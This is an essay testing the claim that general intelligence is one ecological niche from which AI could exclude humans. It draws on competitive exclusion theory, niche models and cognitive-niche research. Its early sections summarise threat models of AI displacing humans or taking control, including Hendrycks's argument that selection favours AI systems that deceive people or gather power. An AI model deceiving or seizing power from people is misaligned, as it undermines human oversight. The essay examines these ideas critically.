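# Does general intelligence occupy a single ecological niche that only one lineage can hold?

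## What does the claim say, and what is an ecological niche?

The single-niche claim is that general cognition defines one ecological niche, which only one lineage can hold in the long run. It applies two ideas from ecology, the niche and competitive exclusion, to artificial intelligence. A niche is roughly the range of environments in which a population can keep itself going. Competitive exclusion occurs when one population eliminates another that lives on the same scarce resource. Writers who make the claim conclude that humans and sufficiently capable machines cannot both last, because the machines would take up a way of life that humans now have to themselves.

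A lineage is a line of descent whose members inherit traits. Species are the usual example, but families of AI models arguably qualify too. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that such families replicate when people deploy them or distil them into new models, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. None of this requires a model to intend to reproduce.

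### The argument and its advocates

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. General cognition, the ability to work out causes, make plans and pick up skills across an open-ended range of problems, defines one ecological niche.
2. Humans hold that niche, and no other living species does.
3. AI systems with general cognition would enter it, and would then depend on the same limiting resources as humans. (A limiting resource is something a population consumes whose supply holds down its growth.)
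4. Two lineages that depend on the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely.
5. So one lineage eventually displaces the other, and if AI is the better competitor, humans are the ones who go.

Much of the argument rests on the word "general". A species under pressure from a specialist can often fall back on food or places that the specialist cannot use, but a competitor with general intelligence could learn to use those too. Given enough time, a modest but steady advantage in turning a shared resource into more copies of itself would be enough for the competitor to displace the species, even without malice or consciousness.

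The chemist Ugo Bardi sets out most of these steps in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude. He starts from the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause, who in 1934 put two species of *Paramecium* in a flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi argues that humans have been alone in the "niche of symbol-manipulating creatures" since the Neanderthals disappeared, and that language models have now joined them. He says selection acts on the models because engineers copy those that perform well and discard the rest, and that the more efficient system displaces the other.

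But he thinks the two would compete for land, which AI systems would need for solar panels and humans need for crops. He still expects them to coexist. He estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the world's ice-free land is bad for solar power and decent for people. He also expects AI to move mostly into space, where a panel receives about 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Humans and AI would then live apart, as grass grows above a treeline and forest below it.

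But an AI in orbit would manipulate symbols just as much as one in Nevada, so if symbol use defined the niche, moving to orbit would not change the AI's niche. Bardi's solution works only because "niche" has by then come to mean a place and a supply of energy. Sharing those may well lead to exclusion, but it is much less clear that sharing an ability does.

An older version comes from the book *Robot* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in Joy's (2000) *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn’t need us*. "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," Moravec wrote. His example was South America, once home to pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. He wrote that when the isthmus of Panama rose, northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems crossed over and eliminated almost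 all of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries competing with one another for "matter, energy, and space" would incidentally push the prices of all three beyond human reach, so that people could no longer afford to live.

Moravec argues from shared resources without first claiming that cognition is a niche, so his argument, unlike Bardi's, would hold even if premise 1 were false. He also explicitly allowed for an exception. Markets are not completely free, he noted, and governments could tax the robots' output and support people in high style, perhaps for a long while. He had already described such an arrangement in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), in which human voters live off taxes on automated companies while the companies gradually move to sites too hot, too dry or too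 poisonous for people. According to Joy, Moravec nevertheless expected robots to succeed humans eventually.

Newer evidence weakens the South American precedent. Biologists long blamed competition from placental carnivores for the loss of the sparassodonts, marsupial relatives that filled the roles of foxes and sabre-toothed cats there. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti estimated from the fossil record how fast sparassodont species appeared and vanished in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (2022). About 17 million years ago, species began to go extinct faster than new ones appeared, and the group was gone by about 3 million years ago. Both rates correlated with the diversity of prey, but neither correlated significantly with the diversity of rival predators. Other correlates included sea level, atmospheric carbon dioxide and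 the rise of the Andes.

The two faunas also didn't meet all at once. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, compiled 325 records of plants and animals crossing between the continents. The crossings began sporadically 23 million years ago and became continuous from about 15 million years ago, long before the isthmus closed around 3 million years ago. The sparassodont work covers only predators, so competition may still have mattered for other southern mammals. A bad precedent also doesn't refute Moravec's point about prices, but he loses his main historical reason for thinking that such meetings normally lead to displacement within a few thousand years.

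The computer scientists Yang and Zhai (2025) make a similar claim in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*. They write that if AI agents were built to survive, humans and AI could be seen as two distinct species competing for finite resources, including economic opportunities, decision-making authority and computing power. But they think survival-driven designs are unlikely to predominate, because such designs would have limited economic use and carry considerable risk. They expect most agents to act as proxies for their owners, so that a contest between an agent and a person is really a contest between two people, one of whom has the better tool. Yang and Zhai also allow that competition may turn into collaboration or mutual adjustment even in the survival-driven case, so they do not assert premise 4.

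Their condition may offer less protection than it seems. Selection works on whatever gets copied, so a model family can spread and displace other families without having survival as a goal. But people do most of the copying at present, and they choose what to copy for their own reasons.

### A neighbouring argument that needs no niche

Many comparisons of AI with a new species make a different point. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) gives the usual form: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities, so if another "species" appears with better ones, humans will lose control over the future, and AI will be that species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. The fate of gorillas now depends largely on what people decide, but people did not gain that power by taking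 the gorillas' food.

Exclusion from a niche and loss of control can each happen without the other. Microbes, which have no intelligence to speak of, exclude one another, and control can pass to a party that has no use for the resources the other lives on. The two arguments also have different implications for the human population, which could remain large and well fed after losing control but would shrink if displaced from its niche.

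An objection to one of these arguments may therefore not apply to the other. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to dominate them. This is a problem for the view that intelligence brings control, but not for the single-niche claim, because elephants and moths live on different things. The same page includes a 2015 remark by Sam Altman that falls somewhere between the two arguments. He says that if two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will come into conflict. The thing he names is being the dominant species. Only one species can hold the top rank, by definition, but it doesn't follow that the species in second place will starve.

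Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also argues from evolution without relying on a shared niche. He argues that competitive pressure leads companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to AI, and that the systems best at spreading become common, including those that deceive people or gather power. He expects AI to be fitter than humans on every dimension, partly because microprocessors run a million to a billion times faster than neurons and software can copy itself. This may be a good reason to fear losing control, which is his main concern, but it is an incomplete argument for the single-niche claim. Bacteria multiply far faster than elephants but have not displaced them, because faster growth eliminates a neighbour only where the two use the same resources or one directly harms the other.

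### Hutchinson's niche

The single-niche claim depends on what "niche" means, and ecologists have defined the word in different ways. Joseph Grinnell, who defined it in 1917, meant where a species can live, given the constraints of its surroundings. A decade later, Charles Elton used it to mean what a species does in those surroundings, above all what it eats.

Both men treated niches as properties of environments (Colwell and Rangel, 2009, *Hutchinson's duality*). Different species could fill the same niche in different places, or it could stay empty. Elton also allowed several species to share a niche. Weasels and foxes, for example, could both occupy the niche of carnivores that prey on small mammals. In *Concluding Remarks*, the closing paper of a 1957 symposium, G. Evelyn Hutchinson instead defined the niche as a property of the species. By his definition, every species has its own niche,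 and there are no empty niches.

This causes some trouble for the usual phrasing of the single-niche claim. When people say that humans "hold" a niche that AI might "enter", they are using the older sense of the word, in which sharing a niche was unremarkable. Hutchinson's formulation of the exclusion principle concerns two species that each have their own niche, and the region where those niches overlap. In those terms, a fair restatement is that the niches of humans and AI would overlap so much, and AI would win so much of the overlap, that humans would have nothing left to live on.

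Hutchinson built his definition one variable at a time, starting with two environmental variables, x₁ and x₂, where "environmental" means any property outside the organisms in question. Each variable has a lower and an upper limit between which the species can survive and reproduce. If the variables are drawn as perpendicular axes, these limits enclose an area, and every point in it represents a state of the environment in which the species could exist indefinitely. The area is a rectangle if the variables act independently, but has some other shape if tolerance of one depends on the value of the other. A third variable turns the area into a volume. Once every ecological factor that matters to the species has an axis, up to xₙ, the result is an n-dimensional hypervolume, which he called the fundamental niche.

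A species' realised niche is the part of its fundamental niche that it still occupies when a competitor is present. If two species have fundamental niches N₁ and N₂, the first species' realised niche is the part of N₁ outside N₂, plus any part of the overlap where it outcompetes the second.

Hutchinson illustrated the idea with two small algae-eating animals in a lake, plotting water temperature on one axis and the size of the algal cells on the other. He gave no figures, but suppose a water flea can live and breed between 5 and 25 °C, on cells between 2 and 30 micrometres across. Its fundamental niche is then a rectangle 20 degrees wide and 28 micrometres high. Water at 10 °C with 8-micrometre cells lies inside the rectangle, but water at 28 °C lies outside it whatever the size of the cells.

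A competitor might live between 15 and 30 °C and eat cells of 10 to 50 micrometres. Its niche would overlap the water flea's from 15 to 25 °C and from 10 to 30 micrometres, an area of 200 of the 560 units in the water flea's rectangle, or about 36 per cent. If the competitor wins everywhere in the overlap, the water flea keeps an L-shaped area made up of cold water with any cells it can eat and warm water with cells smaller than 10 micrometres. Both animals can therefore live in the same warm surface layer, as long as small cells grow there.

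The shape of the niche can matter as much as its limits. Suppose warmth raises the water flea's energy needs so much that small cells no longer keep it alive above 15 °C. That corner of the rectangle disappears, and so does the warm refuge. A refuge must also exist in the physical world. Water fleas in a lake with no cold layer can't use the cold part of their niche, even though it is still part of the niche.

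### Conditions and resources

Temperature and algae are on the same graph, but temperature is a condition that an organism tolerates, while algae are a resource that it uses up. A water flea living at 20 °C doesn't change the temperature for the next one, but each cell it eats leaves one fewer. Colwell and Rangel add that resources respond to the number of consumers, so predicting a realised niche requires modelling the algae as a population too, along with the animals that eat them. Populations can compete only for resources. Space counts as a resource, since a field under solar panels is not available for wheat.

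Two species can live in similar conditions without competing. *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates where fossils of three sabre-toothed predators were found, using two measures of temperature and two of rainfall. On an index from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the South American *Thylacosmilus atrox* scored 0.34 with the northern *Smilodon fatalis* and only 0.1 with *Smilodon populator*. But *Thylacosmilus* lived in Argentina, where nobody has found *S. fatalis*, so those two probably never met. The main comparison used only 28 fossils, and climate data alone couldn't have shown competition for prey.

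This makes the single-niche claim depend more heavily on premise 3. Hutchinson's axes are conditions and resources outside the organism, so general cognition, which is a property of the organism, is not one of them. Reasoning about causes may let a lineage tolerate a wider range of conditions or use resources that others miss. Linking cognition to exclusion requires showing that lineages with this ability end up limited by the same factors, and Moravec named some candidates for those factors.

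### What Hutchinson said his model left out

Hutchinson listed four restrictions of his model, and all of them matter for humans and machines. One is that the model treats every point inside the niche as equally good and every point outside as fatal. In reality, a species does best in some central region and poorly near the edges, so a human population could remain inside its niche and still do poorly.

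He also assumed that every environmental variable can be put in linear order, though he said this was "obviously not possible" given the state of knowledge at the time. Temperatures can be ordered, but kinds of nesting material or prey cannot, unless a measurable property such as body size captures what matters about them. Treating "cognitive tasks" as an axis raises the same problem. Proving a theorem, calming a child and negotiating a lease do not lie along a line, so there are no upper and lower limits to mark. One could order tasks by difficulty, but the order would depend on who or what is doing them, because tasks that are hard for people can be easy for software, and the reverse.

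The model also describes a single instant, so it would place an owl and a hawk that hunt the same mice in separate niches just because one hunts at night, even though every mouse the owl takes is lost to the hawk. Robert MacArthur, a younger ecologist in Hutchinson's circle, suggested counting only the variables over which competition occurs, but Hutchinson thought this did not solve the problem.

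The limits of the human niche also change over time, which makes it harder to define. In *Scaling the human niche*, Hamilton (2025) asks what the fundamental niche of our species would be. It might be the way of life of African populations 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. It might instead be everything people do now, in which case it seems to include an Antarctic research station, the International Space Station and perhaps the Voyager 1 probe. If the ancient way of life is the fundamental niche and the present one is the realised niche, then the realised niche is larger than the fundamental one, which the definition rules out. Hamilton concludes that the classical concept suits a well-defined human population at a fixed time and place, but that the long expansion of the human niche calls for a more dynamic theory. His examples cast doubt on Premise 2's assumption that the human niche is a fixed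 thing to be held or lost.

Finally, the model considers only a few species at a time, treats them as competitors, and makes all other species part of the coordinate system. Anyone applying it to AI therefore has to decide beforehand whether humans are AI's competitors or part of its environment. At present, they are at least partly its environment. Lo and Zhao base their model on the fact that people do much of the work of restoring AI systems after failures, so an AI lineage needs human help to persist. If the niche model includes humans only as competitors, it has no axis for this dependence.

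## When does sharing a niche eliminate all but one species?

Premise 4 of the single-niche claim is that two lineages which depend on the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely. This is a version of ecology's competitive exclusion principle, which Hardin (1960) stated in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He admitted that all four words were ambiguous, and said he wanted the wording to remind readers that nobody yet knew the principle's exact limits.

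The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra had given a more careful version in 1926. He showed that two species limited by the same resource cannot coexist in a limited system under constant conditions. The environment also has to be uniform, because a species that does better in one part of it can survive there. There also has to be enough time for one species to displace the other.

How long elimination takes depends on the size of the advantage. Hardin imagined a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01. Whenever their accounts add up to two million dollars, the bank takes one million, drawing on each account in proportion to its balance. The depositor with the better rate eventually owns everything. If they start with equal balances, that depositor needs about 47,000 years to reach a 99 per cent share. With rates of 2 and 20 per cent, it would take 28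 years. Until someone estimates the advantage, we therefore can't tell how long elimination would take under the single-niche claim.

The shared resource also has to be scarce. Hutchinson discussed two salamander species that live together in the Coastal Ranges of Oregon. One can keep the other out of the best sites, but in an ordinary year so many good sites are empty that this doesn't affect the numbers of either species. Competition for sites can limit their numbers only in abnormally dry years.

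### Gause's experiments

Bardi's essay starts from experiments that Gause described in *The Struggle for Existence*. Gause kept two single-celled animals, *Paramecium caudatum* and the smaller *Paramecium aurelia*, in glass tubes holding 5 cubic centimetres of liquid. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge so that the animals sank, drew off the old liquid and poured in fresh salt solution with a fixed dose of bacteria. The bacteria couldn't multiply in the solution, so the food supply stayed constant, and changing the liquid removed most of the waste. He also took out a tenth of the animals each day, counted them and destroyed them.

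In the tubes with the least food, *P. aurelia* grown alone levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64, so *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food for each unit. When Gause put them together, they were using all the food by the fifth day, with about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. After that, one could grow only if the other shrank. Each day Gause removed a tenth of both populations to count them, and *P. aurelia* grew back faster, regaining a little more than it had lost each time. *P. caudatum* dwindled and disappeared. Every pairing that Gause ran on a constant food supply in this series ended with one species gone.

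Which species died out depended on whether fast growth or tolerance of waste mattered more. The bacterium Gause used as food gave off waste that held back *P. caudatum*. In experiments without that bacterium, he and two colleagues found that *P. caudatum* grew faster, while *P. aurelia* still coped better with waste.

The pairing that ended in coexistence came a year later. Gause, in *The Principles of Biocoenology*, recounted how he had put *P. aurelia* with another relative, *Paramecium bursaria*, on a mixed diet of bacteria and yeast. The bacteria stayed suspended in the upper layer and the yeast settled on the bottom. Both animals could live anywhere in the tube, but *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria and *P. bursaria* of the yeast, and their numbers settled into a stable mixture. (A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, gives *P. caudatum* as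 the partner of *P. bursaria*, with the same division of the food.)

The mixture usually returned to its original balance after a disturbance. But *P. aurelia* was sensitive to waste from *P. bursaria*, so from some starting proportions the two species never returned to that balance. Even where two species can coexist, then, their numbers can depend on the proportions they started in.

### The Lotka-Volterra equations

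Gause analysed his tubes with equations that Volterra and the American mathematician Alfred Lotka had worked out independently. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of two species, then

dn₁/dt = r₁n₁ (K₁ − n₁ − α₁₂n₂) / K₁

dn₂/dt = r₂n₂ (K₂ − n₂ − α₂₁n₁) / K₂

Here r is how fast a species multiplies when there is plenty of room, and K, its carrying capacity, is the number at which it levels off when alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is how much of species 1's room each member of species 2 takes up, compared with a member of species 1. If it is 0.5, two members of species 2 take up as much of that room as one member of species 1.

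Suppose the carrying capacities are 1,000 and 800 and both coefficients are 0.5. Neither population changes when n₁ = 1,000 − 0.5n₂ and n₂ = 800 − 0.5n₁. The solution is 800 of species 1 and 400 of species 2. Both species persist, although species 2 has half the population it would have alone.

If both coefficients rise to 0.9, species 2 dies out whatever the starting numbers. A few members of species 2 arriving among 1,000 of species 1 face the equivalent of 900 competitors in an environment that can support only 800 of their kind, so they decline. A few members of species 1 arriving among 800 of species 2 face the equivalent of only 720 competitors in an environment that can support 1,000 of their kind, so they increase. The change from coexistence to exclusion comes at a coefficient of 0.8.

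*Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) describes the mutual invasion criterion as a current measure of coexistence. The criterion requires that each species be able to increase from low numbers while the other is at its carrying capacity.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't affect the outcome. Multiplying r₁ by a million would bring the two populations to their final sizes sooner but wouldn't change those sizes. This matters for arguments like Hendrycks's, which emphasize how quickly software can copy itself.

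But speed of reproduction did matter in Gause's tubes. He estimated the competition coefficients from food consumption alone, at 1.64 and 0.61. With those values, neither species wins under the equations, so any mixture that used up the food would stay as it was. *P. aurelia* won because Gause removed a tenth of the animals each day and it regrew faster. A fast breeder can gain in the same way wherever something keeps killing members of both populations.

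A head start can matter too. If both coefficients in the example were 1.5, neither species could invade the other, and the one that began with a large enough lead would win. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators put two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions it wasn't always the same one. Hardin thought it far from clear how to interpret this, but the effect of a head start may be relevant.

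### Overlap and fitness

The ecologist Peter Chesson rewrote the condition for coexistence in terms of two quantities. One is niche overlap, which for these equations is the square root of α₁₂ × α₂₁. The other is the fitness ratio, which is K₁/K₂ multiplied by the square root of α₂₁/α₁₂. When the two coefficients are equal, the overlap is just that coefficient and the fitness ratio is K₁/K₂. Both species persist if

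overlap < fitness ratio < 1/overlap

In the example, the fitness ratio is 1,000/800, or 1.25. With an overlap of 0.5, the species can coexist because the ratio lies between 0.5 and 2. With an overlap of 0.9, the ratio would have to lie between 0.9 and about 1.11, so 1.25 is too large.

The table keeps the same two carrying capacities and varies only the overlap.

| Overlap | Species 1 settles at | Species 2 settles at |
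|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 0.25 | 853 | 587 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 914 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0 |

At an overlap of 0.75, species 2 meets the criterion for coexistence but has lost 86 per cent of its population. Coexistence in this sense can therefore include losses that would be disastrous if the species were our own.

The more two species differ in fitness, the less their niches can overlap if both are to survive. If one species is twice as fit as the other, the overlap has to be below 0.5. For a tenfold advantage the limit is 0.1, and for a hundredfold advantage it is 0.01. I think this is the best reason to take the single-niche claim seriously even if its first premise is wrong.

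If AI had a large enough advantage, humans could survive only in a niche almost entirely separate from AI's.

"Fitness" here, however, means how well a species copes with whatever limits its numbers, so being better at chess or chemistry counts only as far as it helps with that. According to *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, a chapter on the same theory, average fitness is easier to define in models than to measure in nature. Ecologists also can't always adjust overlap and fitness separately, since a change in what a species eats may alter both.

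Chesson's review, *Mechanisms of Maintenance of Species Diversity* (2000), distinguishes stabilising mechanisms, which make each species limit its own growth more than its rival's, from equalising mechanisms, which reduce the fitness difference between the species. Equalising mechanisms help because a large fitness difference can cancel the effect of stabilising ones, but on their own they only slow the loser's decline. A handicap on the better competitor would therefore delay the other's exclusion, but lasting coexistence also requires some difference in what limits the two.

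### When one niche lies inside another

In working through the ways two fundamental niches can overlap, Hutchinson set aside the case where they are identical. He wrote that two real species are so unlikely to match at every point that the case is "of no empirical interest". This counts against a version of the single-niche claim in which humans and AI would have exactly the same niche, but its advocates don't need a version that strong.

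One species can eliminate another even when their niches are far from identical, if the other's niche lies wholly inside its own. Suppose a water flea lives between 5 and 25 °C on algal cells of 2 to 30 micrometres, and a competitor can live between 0 and 35 °C on cells of 1 to 60 micrometres. The competitor can use every state of the environment that the water flea can use. If it also outcompetes the water flea in all of them, the water flea has no refuge, and given enough time only the competitor survives.

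This form of premise 4 best fits the worry about general intelligence. A sufficiently capable competitor might learn to use everything people live on, and much that people can't use.

But the competitor has to win everywhere to eliminate the water flea. If the water flea does better in, say, cold water with small cells, both species survive, even though the water flea's niche lies wholly inside its competitor's. A generalist could easily be able to live somewhere without being the best competitor there.

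When the niches only partly overlap, each species has a refuge. Hutchinson's example from the wild was a pair of freshwater shrimps in the British Isles. *Gammarus pulex* can multiply two or three times as fast as *Gammarus duebeni*, and seems to replace it where both can live under constant conditions. *G. duebeni* tolerates more salt, so it has a refuge in brackish water. Even in this well-studied case, nobody could explain why *G. duebeni* is missing from some places on the Isle of Man that look perfectly suitable.

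### Which species wins

The competition coefficients describe how strongly species affect each other but don't explain why. The American ecologist David Tilman studied the resource that species compete for. Simha et al. (2022) count his resource-ratio theory, also called R* theory, among the frameworks behind much of the past century's research on how species interact.

Each consumer species has a resource level, R*, at which its births balance its deaths. Its population grows when the resource is above that level and shrinks when it is below. When several species share one limiting resource under constant conditions, the species with the lowest R* eliminates the others, because it can keep growing after it has pushed the resource below the level they need to maintain their populations.

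Wang and Liu (2019) simulate a simple case in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*. Two consumers each grow at a rate equal to the amount of a shared resource, R, but one dies at a rate of 0.0006 and the other at 0.0005. The longer-lived consumer keeps increasing until R falls to 0.0005. At that level, the other still dies at 0.0006 but grows at only 0.0005, so it dies out.

A slow-growing species that can survive on less of the shared resource can outcompete a wasteful one that grows faster when the resource is plentiful. If general intelligence is a single niche, an AI lineage's speed or intelligence would therefore matter less than how little of the shared resource it needed to sustain itself.

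The same reasoning limits how many species can coexist. At a steady state, each consumer's births must equal its deaths. With one resource, only one quantity, R, can adjust, so two consumers can coexist only if they happen to have exactly the same R*. Three consumers on two resources must meet three conditions with only two adjustable quantities. Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins generalised this in the 1960s to the rule that, at a steady state, the number of consumer species cannot exceed the number of resources. Other limiting factors, such as predators, can raise the number of species that can coexist, just as additional resources can.

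The number of resources sets only an upper limit on how many species can coexist. Two resources can support two species but don't guarantee that both will last, since one species may have the lower R* for both resources.

### Why so many species coexist anyway

Lakes and oceans seem to break the rule. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how dozens of species of microscopic algae could live together in open water. They all need light, carbon dioxide and much the same nutrients, and the water is well mixed, so they have few distinct places to specialise in. Nutrients are also very scarce in summer, which should make competition severe.

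His main answer was that conditions change before any one species of plankton can eliminate the others. He compared the time exclusion takes with the time the environment takes to change. Among laboratory animals in controlled conditions, one species has time to eliminate the rest. Among organisms that live for days or weeks, such as plankton, it may not, because the season changes and favours a different species first. Among animals that live several years, such as birds and mammals, exclusion takes much longer than a season, so the competitors have to cope with the full range of conditions, and one can eventually eliminate the others.

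Humans are like birds and mammals in this respect, so ordinary fluctuations in conditions would probably give them little protection. They would have even less protection against a competitor that spread very quickly, since it might displace them before conditions changed.

Stevenson's simulation shows how a changing environment can let competing species coexist. His simulated foragers lived on a grid of 50 by 50 cells and ate food that grew back. The two species differed only in how readily they bred. In a constant summer, he introduced ten fast breeders among 100 slow ones, and in all ten runs the slow breeders died out, after 654 generations on average. When he alternated summers and winters, the two could coexist, because the slow breeders had stores to survive the winter and the fast breeders recovered quickly in spring. But they coexisted only within a narrow range of season lengths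 and breeding rates. This coexistence was also looser than the mutual invasion criterion requires, because fast breeders that started at their carrying capacity didn't survive the winter. Stevenson therefore tested only fast breeders arriving among slow ones, and judged coexistence by how long both species lasted.

Hutchinson was not fully satisfied with fluctuation as an explanation. If changing conditions controlled the competition among many species, some should die out by chance. Yet microfossils in the mud of Linsley Pond showed that certain diatoms had lived there together for centuries or longer. He thought some lake species might survive on the bottom near the shore and reinvade the open water each year.

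Space can also protect a weaker competitor. In a model by the statistician John Skellam, one plant species always loses when it meets a stronger rival but produces many more seeds. All the plants die each year, leaving the ground clear. The weaker species survives because some of its seeds land where the rival's do not, so a rival that could fill every site would eliminate it.

Predators can also allow competitors to coexist. Hutchinson and MacArthur worked out that two competing prey species can sometimes coexist if a predator limits only one of them, or if each has its own predator. Savile (1960), in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, reported that harsh physical conditions in the Arctic often override competition, and that related plants with extremely similar needs frequently grow together there.

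Species can also coexist because one depends on the other. Some algae need vitamins that others release. Hutchinson pointed out that an efficient species that needs a vitamin can coexist indefinitely with a less efficient species that makes a surplus of it. The efficient species can't eliminate the other without losing its own supply. AI systems that rely on people for repairs, as in Lo and Zhao's model, are in a somewhat similar position, but only while they need the help.

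Wang and Liu found another exception in the way consumers hunt. In their model, two members of the same species can chase the same prey animal. Both are then busy with a single meal, so a species does worse per head as its numbers rise. The stronger competitor therefore limits its own growth before it eliminates its rival. With this change, two consumer species could live on one resource at steady numbers, even when one had a death rate 8 per cent higher than the other.

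### Is the principle a tautology?

The principle has so many exceptions that it may be impossible to refute. Its defenders can count the extinction of one of two similar species as confirmation, and if both survive, they can say that the two must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. LaMont Cole replied to Hardin within months in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), where he argued that there was little reason to believe the principle as usually formulated. He called it a "trite maxim" and warned that it could lead people to neglect important evidence. Justus (2019), in *Ecological Theory and the Superfluous Niche*, cites later ecologists who thought it tautologous or untestable.

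Hardin accepted that nobody could test the exclusion principle by itself, but he didn't see this as a defect. He argued that ecologists should treat it as one part of a larger theory, as scientists treat Newton's first law. Under that law, a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Every body feels some gravity, so no one has ever watched the law operate alone, and an observer could explain away any curved path by pointing to a force. Scientists therefore test the law together with the rest of Newton's physics.

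The comparison makes ecology look more predictive than it is. Newton's law of gravitation gives the size of the force in advance, so a planet in the wrong place would be evidence against the theory. Hardin conceded that ecologists did not yet know what their larger theory was. Tilman's rule partly fills this gap, because a researcher can measure each species' R* while it is alone, predict the winner and run an experiment that could prove the prediction wrong.

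Hutchinson stated the principle in 1957 as the claim that the realised niches of species living together do not intersect. He considered this an empirical generalisation that observers could verify or falsify. If it proved false everywhere, he wrote, that would presumably mean resources are never limiting in nature. Justus objects that Hutchinson's definition of the realised niche already assumes exclusion wherever two niches overlap. A fair test must therefore check whether two animal species limited by one resource continue to live together in the same small part of a constant environment.

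In 1961, Hutchinson called the theory of competitive exclusion "in a certain sense tautological", and he thought this made it useful. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, so if plankton species don't exclude one another, at least one assumption must be false for plankton, and biologists can try to find out which.

Both views can be right. The theorem proves that exclusion follows under the stated conditions, but whether two particular populations meet those conditions is an empirical question. Competitive exclusion can't be cited to show that humans and AI must compete for the same scarce thing, because it assumes such competition.

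### Naming the resource

Justus also points out that Lotka and Volterra derived exclusion without mentioning niches. Gause used the word, but he never explained how to get a competition coefficient from a description of two niches. An argument that goes straight from "same niche" to "one must die out" skips the same step. Anyone who applies the principle outside the laboratory, whether to fossil hominins or to AI, has to name a resource that both populations use up and that limits the size of both.

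General cognition isn't a limiting resource, because people don't use it up. When one person proves a theorem, there is no less reasoning left for everyone else. Land or energy could be a limiting resource. But someone who chose land would have to show that land shortages limit both the human population and the spread of AI, and that AI could keep expanding after people had too little land left to replace themselves.

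## What did the authors of the term "cognitive niche" mean by it?

The term "cognitive niche" comes from the study of human evolution. The anthropologists Tooby and DeVore (1987) used it in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling* to explain how ordinary natural selection could have turned an ape into an animal as unusual as a human. They listed fifteen human features that they considered unique among animals, including language, the controlled use of fire, elaborate trading of favours, and war between coalitions of men. Six other features, such as walking on two legs and heavy investment by fathers in their young, occur in other animals but set humans apart from the apes.

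Other researchers had tried to reconstruct our ancestors by using a living species, such as the baboon or the chimpanzee, as a model. Tooby and DeVore objected that the traits humans share with chimpanzees can't explain how the two differ. They compared the method to studying the Earth by debating whether it most resembles Mars or Jupiter, when Newton's law of gravitation could supply many of the missing facts. They wanted a similar set of principles for human evolution that would explain our unusual features together.

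### A way past other organisms' defences

Their explanation starts with food. Apart from fruits whose seeds need animals to spread them, nearly everything an animal eats is part of an organism that would do better not to be eaten. Plants therefore evolve poisons, and prey animals evolve speed, armour or burrowing. The animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences. Attack and defence both depend on genes, so they change only over many generations, and an animal can do little to alter its defences during its own life. New forms of attack also evolve slowly because each small step has to benefit the attacker.

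Humans can skip those steps. Someone who understands cause and effect can plan a series of actions to get the food and carry it out the same day. Tooby and DeVore called these "surprise" attacks, because nothing in the prey's evolutionary past has prepared it for them. They thought this ability had made thousands of species available as food, including animals in burrows, tubers, nuts, shellfish, and plants that are poisonous until cooked. The prey could respond only by evolving, which in their view explains why so many species died out as humans spread into new habitats.

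This differs from competitive exclusion. The losing *Paramecium* in Gause's tubes died out because another species ate its food, whereas Tooby and DeVore were describing species that humans ate. An AI that could outwit people might harm them in a comparable way without needing the same resources. But people would be better placed than most prey, because they can also devise new defences within a lifetime. The AI's advantage would depend on how much faster it could improvise than people.

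Tooby and DeVore treated many of the other odd human features as parts of the same way of life. Tools are objects people use to carry out plans. Language lets people exchange their models of causes, so nobody has to discover everything alone. A useful discovery can benefit the finder's relatives and descendants for generations, so the ability is most valuable in an animal that lives in groups. Because the plans can suit any surroundings, humans could move into almost every habitat on land.

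The same ability would be useful to many animals, so the two authors also had to explain why our lineage developed it and others didn't. They thought dexterous hands were a precondition, which limited the candidates to certain primates. Walking upright may have helped by letting our ancestors gather materials in one place and carry the results elsewhere. The savannah also had more meat than the forest, and meat could have supplied the large amount of energy that a bigger brain uses.

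### Know-how, cooperation and language

In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) used the idea to answer a puzzle raised in 1870 by Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection. Wallace thought that foragers had no use for a brain capable of science and law, so natural selection couldn't have given them one. Pinker replied that the brain's abilities evolved for a way of life based on causal reasoning and cooperation. He called this way of life the cognitive niche, though he admitted he was stretching the ecologists' term "niche".

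People later reused those abilities to reason about abstract subjects as if they were physical. English speakers say that an inheritance "went to Fred", as though the money had travelled along a road. Whether an object moves to Fred or he inherits money, we can infer that he has it now and didn't have it before.

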